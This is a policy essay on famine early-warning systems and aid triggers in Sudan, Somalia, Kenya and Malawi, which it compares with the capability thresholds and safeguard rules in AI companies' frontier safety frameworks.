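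The committee ruled on Zamzam alone because of the specific requests it had received, according to the Panafrican News Agency. FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Alert* (2024) also mapped conditions in two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but the IPC did not classify famine there until December.

By then the government had suspended its participation in the IPC. Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024) says the agriculture minister did so in a letter of 23 December. Dabanga's *Famine declared in five areas of Sudan as govt withdraws from IPC* quotes his complaint about "unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity".

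The IPC published its analysis the next day anyway. It found famine in Zamzam, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, and among residents and displaced people in the Western Nuba Mountains. Analysts projected famine in five more areas of North Darfur by May 2025, according to WFP's *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan*. The analysis estimated that 638,000 people were in famine conditions, according to The New Arab's *Sudan government rejects UN-backed famine declaration* (2024).

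The foreign ministry rejected the findings on 29 December. JURIST reports that the government also wanted the IPC to consult the government's team before publishing, and that the minister said the IPC had ignored Sudan's messages about discrepancies in the analysis. If that is true, the complaint about procedure was fair. But by leaving the IPC, the government gave up its formal means of pursuing the complaint.

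### What analysts could see in 2026

In spring 2026 the IPC was still analysing Sudan remotely, with a team of 25 specialists working from 25 March to 10 April. It published the results on 14 May with a note that they did not necessarily reflect the views of stakeholders in Sudan. The IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026) estimates that 19.5 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, including 135,000 in Phase 5. No area was in famine, but 14 were at risk of it.

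These figures were an apparent improvement. Arab News' *Almost 20 million people in Sudan still face acute hunger, monitors say* puts the previous autumn's estimate at 21.2 million people, and SustainabilityHQ's *New Figures on Hunger in Sudan* (2026) gives the earlier number of areas at risk as 20. But in El Fasher and Kadugli, two towns that had been in famine, the IPC attributed the improvement largely to people having left, some of whom had found more food elsewhere.

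In Um Baru, a remote part of North Darfur, surveyors found 52.9 per cent of children acutely malnourished, above the famine threshold of 30 per cent. In neighbouring Kernoi the rate was 34 per cent. Neither area was classified as in famine, because malnutrition data alone cannot support even the weaker grade of famine. Fighting had kept out the people who could have collected the other evidence needed. Many residents were reportedly living in the bush, beyond the reach of aid workers. The committee asked for permission to do a full assessment.

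The projections are easy to misread. Only 56 of Sudan's 195 areas had enough new data for a projection, and for 24 of those the analysts inferred conditions from similar areas nearby. Another 79 areas kept their previous classification for February to May.

| Period | Areas covered | People analysed | In Phase 3 or worse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–May 2026 | All 195 | 47.5 million | 19.5 million | 41% |
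| February–May 2026 | 56 | 8.3 million | About 5.0 million | 60% |
| June–September 2026 | Same 56 | 8.3 million | 5.6 million | 67% |
| October 2026–January 2027 | Same 56 | 8.3 million | 4.9 million | 59% |

Analysts expected the number of hungry people to rise by about 600,000 over the summer in the areas they could compare. Comparing only the national total with the projections would suggest a fall from 19.5 million to 5.6 million. The IPC warned readers about this on the first page.

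The projections also assumed average or better rain and a good harvest. The analysts therefore took Beliel, in South Darfur, off the list of areas at risk from October. Instead, El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought severe drought to more than half of Sudan, and crops failed, according to IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026).

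That page accompanied an alert on 12 October. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports that surveyors in Eastern Jebel Marra, also in South Darfur, had found 38 per cent of children acutely malnourished in one camp and 30.8 per cent in another. Child deaths in the surveyed camps had reached emergency levels, according to IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. Eastern Jebel Marra had not been among the 14 areas at risk in May.

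### Why governments refuse a famine finding

The RSF besieged El Fasher for much of this time, so the government could have used the famine findings against its enemy. It rejected them instead, which suggests that it feared other consequences besides being blamed for causing the hunger.

Reputation is still part of the explanation. In *why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, Ferris quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. If famine is a political failure, a government that accepts a famine finding is admitting to that failure, even when another force is besieging the town.

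The minister's letter appealed to sovereignty. A government that has lost a region still wants to decide who enters it, and a famine finding strengthens the case for sending aid across the border without its consent. In February 2024, Sudan's government had closed the Adré crossing from Chad into RSF-held Darfur to aid. It reopened the crossing two weeks after the Zamzam finding. The finding probably added to the pressure to reopen it, though diplomats had been asking for months.

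A government that endorses a finding by the Famine Review Committee might also be endorsing evidence for a future prosecution of its own commanders or allies. In May 2026 the committee described the targeted destruction of markets, clinics and water points around Um Baru as depriving people of "objects indispensable for their survival". The treaties that prohibit starvation as a method of warfare use almost the same phrase.

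Finally, a famine finding can affect the war by prompting calls for a truce. In late October 2026, Britain and 31 partners warned of famine and urged both sides to lift restrictions on aid, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Is Rising in Sudan As 19.5 Million Face Acute Hunger* (2026). An organisation representing displaced people called for a 90-day truce. Days later, Sudan's foreign ministry called the food situation reassuring and denied there was a famine, Al-Shorouk's *خارجية السودان* (2026) reports.

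A statement from Sumud, a civilian alliance opposed to the army's rule, accused the ministry of attacking calls for a truce and putting its own power ahead of people's lives (*بيان حول إنكار السلطة المعينة بواسطة قيادة القوات المسلحة لخطر المجاعة*, Sudanile, 2026). Sumud's account of the motive is partisan, but a truce would have limited the army's freedom to fight, which gave the ministry a reason to play down the hunger.

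### Tigray and Pibor

A reluctant government cannot always stop a famine finding from being published. In 2020, South Sudan's working group, which includes government officials, could not agree on how severe the hunger was in Pibor county. The Famine Review Committee concluded that part of the county was probably in famine, and the IPC published that conclusion in December without the government's endorsement.

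A civil war began in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. The federal government could restrict access to the region and withhold its endorsement of IPC findings. The IPC still published an analysis in June 2021 that put more than 350,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas in Phase 5, which the government did not endorse. The committee later warned of a risk of famine, but the IPC never classified one.

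None of the three governments prevented publication. Ethiopia's came closest to preventing a famine finding, and restrictions on access and information probably helped it more than its refusal to endorse the analysis did. Um Baru fits this pattern.

### Ways around a veto

The IPC and its partners have used three methods to publish without a government's agreement.

| Method | Example | Main cost |
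|---|---|---|
| Independent review at a partner's request | Zamzam, July 2024 | Reviewers may examine only the places that partners ask about |
| An alert that is not a classification | Sudan, October 2026 | It does not settle whether there is a famine |
| Publication without the government's endorsement | Sudan, December 2024 and May 2026 | Analysts may lose local data, and agencies may lose access |

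Independent review preserves the most legitimacy because the reviewers took no part in the original dispute. But the resulting map of famine depends partly on who asked for a review and where. A government can also portray the reviewers as foreigners overruling its own experts.

Alerts are quicker because they do not need a full analysis or a consensus, but they are also easier to deny. In October 2026 the foreign ministry could say that Sudan had no famine without contradicting the IPC, which had not classified one. But the word "reassuring" was inconsistent with the surveys from Eastern Jebel Marra.

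Publishing without the government's endorsement makes the whole analysis public, but the agencies that supply the data still need the government's permission to work. The head of one aid organisation in Sudan, speaking on condition of anonymity, warned that the withdrawal could undermine relief efforts, according to Arab News' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), which FAO and WFP coordinate, lists difficulty getting authorisation to collect or share data among the main reasons countries drop out of the global figures.

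These drawbacks are probably worth accepting when the alternative is silence about a famine. But an outside body can overrule a government on whether there is a famine much more easily than it can replace the government's cooperation. AI evaluators may have the same problem with developers. If a regulator publishes an adverse finding over a company's objection, it could then have more trouble testing the company's next model, unless the law guarantees access.

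### The monitoring shrinks

In January 2025, a month after Sudan left the IPC, the United States froze foreign aid and FEWS NET went offline. Sudan had now lost both sources for the Zamzam review, a working group that included the government and an independent monitoring service. FEWS NET was offline for most of the period for which the IPC had projected famine in five more areas of North Darfur.

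*As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (Mersie, 2025) reported in April that FEWS NET's closure had also crippled the IPC's ability to gather data. FEWS NET returned in June. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that FEWS NET missed two of its three regular assessment rounds for the year.

By June 2026, FEWS NET was again producing monthly estimates that looked eight months ahead (Button 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). FEWS NET states on its website that its information does not represent the views of the US government. That distance from the government could help after the dispute over North Gaza, but it does not protect the service from another funding freeze.

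Household surveys have not recovered in the same way. WFP conducted about 1.1 million interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. These rounded figures imply a fall of 27 per cent. The World Bank and the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* repeat the figures, but the *Global Report* gives the fall as 30 per cent. The figures appear to originate with WFP, since Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, helped to write their earliest published source, the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*.

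WFP also cut its rounds of household data collection from two a year to one, used smaller samples, and stopped monitoring some places it considered less vulnerable. In 2025, 18 of its country offices monitored hunger in real time, down from 35 in 2022. FAO's household interviews fell by 31 per cent. In Sudan, fewer than half of the malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place.

The savings were small. WFP spends about $30 million a year on all its data collection, equal to half a per cent of the $6 billion in food aid that the IPC scale helps to direct.

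OCHA's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) gives a less alarming picture. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, checks whether a standard set of data is available and up to date for 22 crises, and the share that passed fell only from 74 to 68 per cent. Agencies had protected coverage of the worst crises by collecting data less often and in fewer places. The two accounts are compatible, because a survey can meet OCHA's standard with a much smaller sample. OCHA also expected the effects to become more visible in 2026, as agencies carried out staff cuts they had postponed.

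### When missing data look like good news

The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* counts 266 million people in acute hunger in 2025, fewer than the year before. It attributes the fall mainly to missing data. Of the 65 countries and territories selected, 18 had no usable data, the worst coverage in ten years. Five of the missing populations, including Ethiopia's, together had more than 27 million people in acute hunger in 2024. If that number had not changed, including them would bring the 2025 total to about 293 million.

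The share of people in acute hunger is a better guide, because leaving a country out removes its people from both the hungry count and the population total. According to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026), that share rose slightly. The share can still mislead if hunger in the missing countries is unusually high or low.

A blank on the map also doesn't show why a country is missing. Its government may have refused permission, donors may have stopped paying for surveys, or nobody may have thought it was at risk. A list of AI models' test results would have the same flaw if untested models looked the same as those that had passed. Recording "not assessed" as a separate result, with the reason and the date of the last assessment, would fix both problems.

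Cutting back monitoring in places that seem safe is reasonable when money is short, but a new crisis is most likely to go unnoticed there. In March 2026 OCHA gave the example of southern Africa, where WFP was closing its regional office, and warned that weaker monitoring could delay help in the next El Niño. The share of Zambia's population that IPC analyses covered fell by about 40 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and Malawi's by 17 per cent. In November, FAO and WFP added parts of southern Africa to their list of places where hunger was likely to worsen significantly, and warned that El Niño could bring drought there (Schoenthaler 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

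## Money released by a trigger

Some funds and governments have written an IPC phase, a rainfall forecast or another indicator into their spending rules, so that a warning releases money. Aid agencies call this *anticipatory action*, meaning aid released on a forecast under rules and funding agreed beforehand. Early projects were tiny, and one reached only 350 households. *Anticipatory action* (2022), a paper by staff of the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, reports that OCHA's first schemes reached 2.2 million people in Somalia, Ethiopia and Bangladesh between July 2020 and June 2022.

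### Trigger, plan and money

OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) divides a scheme into three parts: a trigger based on a forecast, a plan of activities that UN agencies and their partners will start once conditions reach the trigger, and money that a donor has already promised for the plan. An activity qualifies for the plan only if it would reduce the harm, there is time for it before needs peak, and the agencies have the staff and supplies to carry it out.

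OCHA's money comes from the general pool of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), not from a separate fund that would go unused in good years. But CERF can pay only after conditions reach the trigger, so someone else has to fund the preparations. *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (Bharadwaj, King and Budimir, 2025) distinguishes "build" funding, which sets up a scheme, from "fuel" funding, which pays for the response.

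### Somalia: a drought plan without a drought

OCHA and its partners drafted their first plan, for drought in Somalia, in 2019. Its trigger had two conditions:

- projections put more than 20 per cent of the population in Phase 3 or worse;
- they also show either a further 5 per cent increase in that group or more than 2.5 per cent of the population in Phase 4 or worse.

In 2020, floods, COVID-19 and the worst locust infestation in at least 25 years hit Somalia together. Analysts projected that 3.5 million people, or 22 per cent of the population, would be in Phase 3 or worse between July and September. On 19 June the head of OCHA, Mark Lowcock, activated the plan and agreed to release up to $15 million. The first project started four weeks later, according to CERF.

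The Somalia pilot was planned for drought, but no drought occurred. *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (Gettliffe, 2021) draws on 24 interviews and on observation of planning meetings. OCHA went ahead partly on the principle of "action as default", because a trigger is meant to reduce doubt about when to act. But the agencies then had to reconsider which activities to fund, where and when, and they found it very hard to fit a single plan to three crises with different timetables. Gettliffe thought it unclear how much the activities had reduced the harm. The main constraint seemed to be the agencies' capacity to carry out projects, rather than money.

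Delivery was uneven. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) bought six million doses of goat vaccine by October, but the vaccinations, which another donor was supposed to pay for, did not begin until late February 2021. CERF counted 638,718 people reached, excluding the 900,000 whom the vaccinations were meant to help. Centre for Humanitarian Change's *Anticipatory action to mitigate drought-induced crises* (2022) found that activities under the 2020 allocation were still running in December 2021, and that many just continued existing programmes.

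Axiom's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021) surveyed people helped by four of the projects. The share who said help had come early ranged from 30 per cent for a water project to 55 per cent for cash payments. Although 70 per cent said the aid had improved their lives, people gave average scores of only 4.6 to 5.1 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend. Axiom could not explain these low scores. Many people said they had needed help most between January and March 2020, months before the trigger, though the survey's answers depend on memory.

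Somalia's UN humanitarian coordinator said in CERF's report that the money, together with other donations, had kept 500,000 people out of Phases 3 and 4. That is the difference between the 2.1 million people analysts had projected would be in Phase 3 or worse in late 2020 and the 1.6 million they estimated in January 2021. The coordinator therefore attributed the whole forecasting error to aid. But the forecasts had been too high even before the new projects could have made much difference. For July to September, analysts had projected 3.5 million people, but the later estimate was 1.3 million.

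The plan's second activation, in February 2021, was for an actual drought. Analysts projected that 21.5 per cent of Somalis could be in Phase 3 or worse, and CERF allocated $20 million to help 661,166 people. By then the October to December rains had already been poor. The Centre for Humanitarian Change judged that forecasts could have justified action as early as August or September 2020. The trigger itself caused part of the delay because it required a fifth of the country to be projected to reach Phase 3. People the centre interviewed in Somalia and Kenya said thresholds were generally so high that many people already needed help by the time a threshold was reached.

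### Kenya: drought phases and cash transfers

Kenya's National Drought Management Authority (NDMA) grades the country's dry counties every month as normal, alert, alarm or emergency. Counties have contingency plans for water, livestock and food, and they can ask the NDMA for money to carry them out as their grade worsens.

A separate scheme, the Hunger Safety Net Programme, pays households directly. It gives regular cash, about $27 a month in 2016, to up to 100,000 of the poorest households in four northern counties. The government also registered the other households in those counties, ranked them all by wealth and opened bank accounts for most of them. *Shock-responsive social protection in practice* (Fitzgibbon, 2016) reports that this allowed the government to send emergency cash to any of these households within about two weeks of a decision.

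The trigger is the Vegetation Condition Index, which satellites update every ten days. It places current greenness on a scale from 0, the lowest on record for that place and time of year, to 100, the highest. Severe drought in a sub-county extends payments to 50 per cent of its households, starting with the poorest, and extreme drought extends them to 75 per cent. NDMA's *Role of National Governments in addressing shock-responsive social protection* (2023) defines severe drought as an index of 21 to 29 and extreme drought as an index below 15, but does not give a separate share for the "very severe" band in between. Payments stop once the index recovers. The designers used 14 years of satellite data to estimate an average cost of $6–7 million a year.

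Fitzgibbon thinks the scheme worked without controversy because officials had negotiated the rules in advance. But according to the independent review of the first payments (Hunger Safety Net Programme, 2016), officials did not settle on the 50 and 75 per cent shares until March 2015, though drought had reached the thresholds by February. In April they paid 90,000 extra households for January to March. They changed the formula for the next payment, in May, so that moderately affected sub-counties also received a share.

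County officials told the reviewers that they distrusted the index. Many believed that an invasive shrub, *Prosopis*, made dry land look green from space. The reviewers called this a misconception but still recommended site visits to check the satellite readings. The NDMA let counties add badly affected places next to areas that had passed the threshold. This probably made the payments fairer, though it reintroduced some of the discretion that the index was supposed to remove.

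Fitzgibbon noted in 2016 that no financial instrument yet guaranteed the payments. Kenya has since created a National Drought Emergency Fund, but it is small. Under the rules the NDMA described in 2023, up to 40 per cent of the fund goes to drought response, and a quarter of that is reserved for extra cash transfers. *Drought agency fails to curb losses as communities struggle to survive* (Mutura, 2026) reports that the fund received 500 million shillings in the 2025–26 budget. If those shares still applied, up to 50 million shillings would be reserved, enough for one monthly payment of 2,700 shillings to about 18,500 households.

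Two poor rainy seasons in 2025 caused another severe drought. In January 2026 the deputy president announced 6 billion shillings for the response, twelve times the fund's budget for the year. By the end of the month two million people urgently needed food aid. The government paid 870 million shillings to 132,780 households through the cash programme (NDMA (2026)), so the payment system works when it has money.

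The county plans have a similar weakness. In the previous drought, the Centre for Humanitarian Change judged that anticipatory action in Kenya could reasonably have started as early as January or February 2021, but counties did not draw on the NDMA's contingency money until July. Some of its interviewees attributed the delay to a requirement that counties show a drought emergency was already under way. If so, the rule held back money meant for early action until an emergency had begun.

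### Malawi and basis risk

African Risk Capacity sells drought insurance to African governments. Its software, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate crop losses and the cost of helping the people affected. The insurer pays if the estimated cost passes a level written into the policy. Nobody has to survey the damage first, which should make payment quick.

Malawi paid $4.7 million to insure against drought in the 2015–16 season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. El Niño then brought drought, and in April 2016 the government declared a national emergency. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* puts the number of food-insecure people at 6.7 million, but the software's estimate was too low to trigger a payout.

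This is an example of *basis risk*, the risk that an index doesn't match what people actually suffer. An index can also trigger a payment in a year when harvests are good.

African Risk Capacity traced the fault to an assumption about maize. It had set up the model for varieties that take 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to maize that takes 90 days. The timing of the rain matters as much as the total. Rain that returns in the fourth month can still help a 130-day crop, but a 90-day crop will already have ripened or failed. The rain in 2015–16 was particularly bad for the faster maize. After the insurer corrected the growing period, the model's result was reasonably close to conditions on the ground, and Malawi qualified for a payout under a revised policy.

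Malawi's finance minister announced the payout of about $8.1 million on 16 November, seven months after the emergency declaration. The insurer still had to approve the government's spending plan before releasing the money (EnviroNews Nigeria (2016)). It came to about $1.20 for each food-insecure person, so even a prompt payment would have met only a small part of the need.

The payout depended partly on an outdated assumption about farming. African Risk Capacity concluded that its technical engine was robust, which may be true of the calculations. The hunger in Malawi was too widespread to overlook, but the same error in a smaller drought might have gone unnoticed. An evaluation published by FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, found considerable distrust of the software in Malawi and Kenya. It linked the reliability problems to the short time countries had to adapt the model before signing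 a policy.

GFDRR (2017) demonstrated a way to find such weaknesses, using Malawi's maize as one of its cases. Analysts vary the model's inputs, one at a time or together, and see how much the result changes. If the insurer and the government had varied the growing period this way before signing, they might have seen that the payout depended on it and checked what farmers were planting.

Tests of AI models probably carry basis risk too. A developer might test a model by itself while users increasingly connect it to other software, so the test score could stay below a threshold even after the danger had risen above it. As with the maize, the developer would have to keep checking how people use the model.

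### Automatic payment or human sign-off

An automatic trigger can release money quickly. When floods threatened Bangladesh in 2020, CERF released money within hours of the trigger, and agencies helped about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

The schemes' speeds are not strictly comparable, because the sources start the clock at different points.

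| Scheme | Basis for payment | Room for human judgement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 | Flood trigger | Little once conditions reach the trigger | Money within hours, aid within five days |
| Somalia, 2020 | IPC projections | Head of OCHA approves | Four weeks from approval to first project |
| Kenya, cash transfers | Satellite vegetation index | Counties can add nearby areas | About two weeks from a decision |
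| Malawi, 2016 | Modelled drought losses | Insurer revised the policy | Seven months from national emergency to announcement |

A person's sign-off does not seem to have caused the longest delays. In Somalia, Lowcock's approval took little time compared with the months that agencies needed to carry out the projects. In Malawi, people had to override the automatic rule because its result was wrong. Discretion caused more trouble in Kenya's contingency fund, where counties apparently had to prove an emergency before they could get money. Lowcock, by contrast, started from a presumption in favour of paying. What officials have to justify therefore seems to matter more than whether they are involved.

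An override also leaves the people who need the money dependent on whoever holds it. Malawi got its payout because the insurer agreed to change the policy after the season ended. An insurer less concerned about its reputation could have kept to the contract.

Automatic rules limit political interference once a crisis has begun, and Fitzgibbon reports that Kenyan politicians appreciated having objective rules to support their decisions. But politicians can still influence the choice of index, each area's share and the size of the fund. Satellite readings are hard to manipulate, but they cover only one cause of hunger. Somalia's trigger used IPC projections, which can reflect any cause but depend on analysts' judgement. Michelson and colleagues found that working groups tended to place areas just below the 20 per cent line for Phase 3. If a payment depends on a national figure of 20 per cent,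 analysts could be similarly tempted to move their estimate above or below that line, though there is no evidence that this happened in Somalia.

Designers can reduce errors by giving a scheme more than one chance to act. *Anticipatory action* describes a drought trigger for Chad with two parts. From March to June, analysts check each month whether forecasts give at least a 42.5 per cent chance of below-average rain across a fifth or more of the region. In September, they check whether plant growth has fallen to 80 per cent of its long-term average. The second check can catch a drought that the forecasts missed, but money released in September comes too late for anything that had to be done before the rains.

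For sudden disasters such as floods, CERF has a readiness stage, when it pays for limited preparations, and a later action stage, so a false alarm at the first stage costs less. Where the data are too poor for a formal trigger, people can still act on judgement. In South Sudan, OCHA decided against a formal flood scheme because it had no validated forecasts, but it released aid ahead of exceptional flooding that analysts expected.

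### Whether acting early saves lives or money

The best evidence comes from Bangladesh, where researchers at the University of Oxford and the Centre for Disaster Protection compared households that received cash before extreme flooding with households that did not receive it. *Anticipatory action* says that three months later, recipients were eating more, reported greater wellbeing and had higher earning potential, but it does not give the size of these effects.

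Most of this comparison is between cash and no cash, so it cannot show whether the same money would have done less good after the flood. The effects were largest for households that received the cash earlier, which is more relevant to that question. The paper was written by OCHA staff who run such schemes, and even they call the evidence on the best timing "slim".

Estimates of financial returns are more precise but less secure. The Centre for Humanitarian Change cites two:

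- FAO estimated that each dollar it spent on early action in northern Kenya brought nearly $3.50 in benefits, from extra milk and from animals that survived or stayed healthier.
- Save the Children estimated a return of £1.61 per pound, counting social as well as economic benefits, and found that households gained even if the predicted crisis never came.

Both figures depend on how the researchers valued the benefits and on what they thought would have happened without the aid. They measure benefits to households, not savings to donors. The estimates for Wajir that Bailey cited do concern donors' costs, but they come from modelling rather than a trial.

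None of these studies measured deaths. Keeping families fed and animals alive probably saves lives, but nobody has shown how many more lives a triggered payment saves than the same payment made a few months later. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that work only before a certain point, such as vaccinating children before measles spreads or feeding livestock before they die. For general cash or food aid, the benefit of acting early is plausible but less certain.

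The benefit also depends on what a country can do with the money. The Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* examines a newer policy that provides forecasts and money for early action. The paper's economic model suggests that the policy helps countries that cannot already act early, for example because they lack forecasts or funds. The policy did not pay out in its first year, so its full benefits are hard to assess.

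### Better forecasts and weak incentives

In September 2018 the World Bank announced the Famine Action Mechanism, a partnership with the UN, the Red Cross, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A machine-learning model called Artemis would combine data from sources such as satellites, mobile phones and social media to identify food crises that might become famines. Its alerts would trigger funding and action plans that donors, governments and aid agencies had prepared (Cheney 2018, *Tech companies join in effort to help prevent famine*).

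Allison Namias Grossman, a political scientist who had interviewed more than 30 people involved in emergency aid in Washington and Niger, objected in The Monkey Cage that the main barriers were political. FEWS NET and national governments already forecast food crises, but donors regularly gave too little, and governments could refuse aid or deny a crisis. Another forecast might make matters worse, because governments and donors could choose whichever analysis supported what they already wanted to do.

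The record since then largely supports her. Kenya has had a drought authority, a monthly warning system and a working cash scheme, but it still entered the 2025–26 drought with a small emergency fund. Her objection applies less strongly to the funding half of the mechanism. A rule that requires payment makes officials less afraid of being blamed for a false alarm, and CERF's payments in Somalia and Bangladesh show that such rules can work.

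A trigger can only release money that someone has already committed. CERF spent just over $60 million on its pilots in the two years to June 2022, less than 6 per cent of its total spending. The $15 million it released for Somalia in 2020 was 1.5 per cent of what the humanitarian response there needed that year. Donors are probably easier to persuade before a crisis, when the cost is hypothetical, but they can also promise too little to matter. A payment rule also cannot make a government admit aid workers.

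## AI companies' capability thresholds

AI companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds, much as anticipatory aid schemes tie money to a threshold. The companies set these out in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Most of these documents stem from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risk and explain how they would keep their models below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below the thresholds.

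Companies have only partly complied with the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. Two of these, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the 16 original signatories, so six of the 16 had no policy on the list. Only eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, although this was the strongest of the commitments. The commitments carry no penalties and, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined.

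### From capability to safeguard

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, shows how the parts of a framework fit together. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the steps are:

1. Google names the danger, which is that a model could help someone prepare or carry out an attack.
2. It defines a "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
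3. It tests a new model before first releasing it outside the company. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, to approximate the systems that others might build with it.
4. If the model has reached the level, Google applies safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, make misuse harder. Security safeguards protect the weights from theft.

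Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set thresholds for different dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, starting with AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google also has thresholds for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

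### Who decides

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| What happens at a threshold | Anthropic carries out its planned safeguards and publishes its reasoning | Google applies safeguards and must accept the remaining risk before release | The advisory group reviews the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy |
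| How the company can relax its safeguards | It promises only its own plans, and can change them | It can accept weaker safeguards if rival models are as capable and less protected | It can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI says that before using its clause on rivals, it would confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The clause still drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported on it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, for legal compliance, but said the earlier one remained the foundation of its approach.

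All three companies decide for themselves whether the models they want to release are safe to release. None has an outside body that can reject its conclusion, as the Famine Review Committee can reject a conclusion about famine. Anthropic comes closest. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on comparison with rivals. Anthropic must also commission an outside review if a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important evidence. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a decision, and their comments may arrive after the company has made it.

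Companies have reason to take their rivals into account, because withholding a dangerous capability adds little protection if it is already freely available elsewhere. Google says its recommended security levels would have limited social value unless the whole industry adopted them. But if every company is allowed to match its least careful rival, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

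### Acting on doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which were stronger than those it had used for any earlier model. The company applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed its threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not concluded that the model had done so.

The decision followed from the way Anthropic had written its rule. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could deploy or store a model in either of two situations:

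- the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds;
- the model had passed a threshold, but the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

A model with ambiguous results did not meet the first condition, so Anthropic had to treat it as if it had passed the threshold. The policy had worked this way since October 2024, when Anthropic replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of the thresholds. This requirement is a limited form of the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to carry.

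Anthropic also had fairly little to lose if the alarm was false. The ASL-3 package includes classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security. Most customers never ask about biological weapons, so Anthropic could add these protections and still sell the model. The episode is therefore a poor guide to whether a company would pause development on equally ambiguous evidence.

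Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users jailbreaking the model, and that the few employees capable of stealing it added little to the risk. This is plausible, but changing a requirement just before having to meet it raises the same suspicion as the IPC's arm-circumference threshold did in Gaza.

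To handle uncertainty, Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. An alert is meant to go off early enough that a model cannot reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Karnofsky proposed a similar buffer. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards.

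The plan can also be to raise the alert threshold, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. However, the framework doesn't limit how often Google may raise the threshold, and a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its own tests are too easy.

Anthropic's response to doubt was stronger than Google's. Its rule required the safeguards themselves, whereas a Google alert guarantees only an assessment and a plan. Google's version resembles the modest triggers that Bailey thought workable for famine. It is less likely to waste effort on a false alarm, but it leaves more to the judgement of people inside the company.

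### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic required safeguards at each of its thresholds and had committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

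In its new policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that can help make known biological weapons, the difference is small, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

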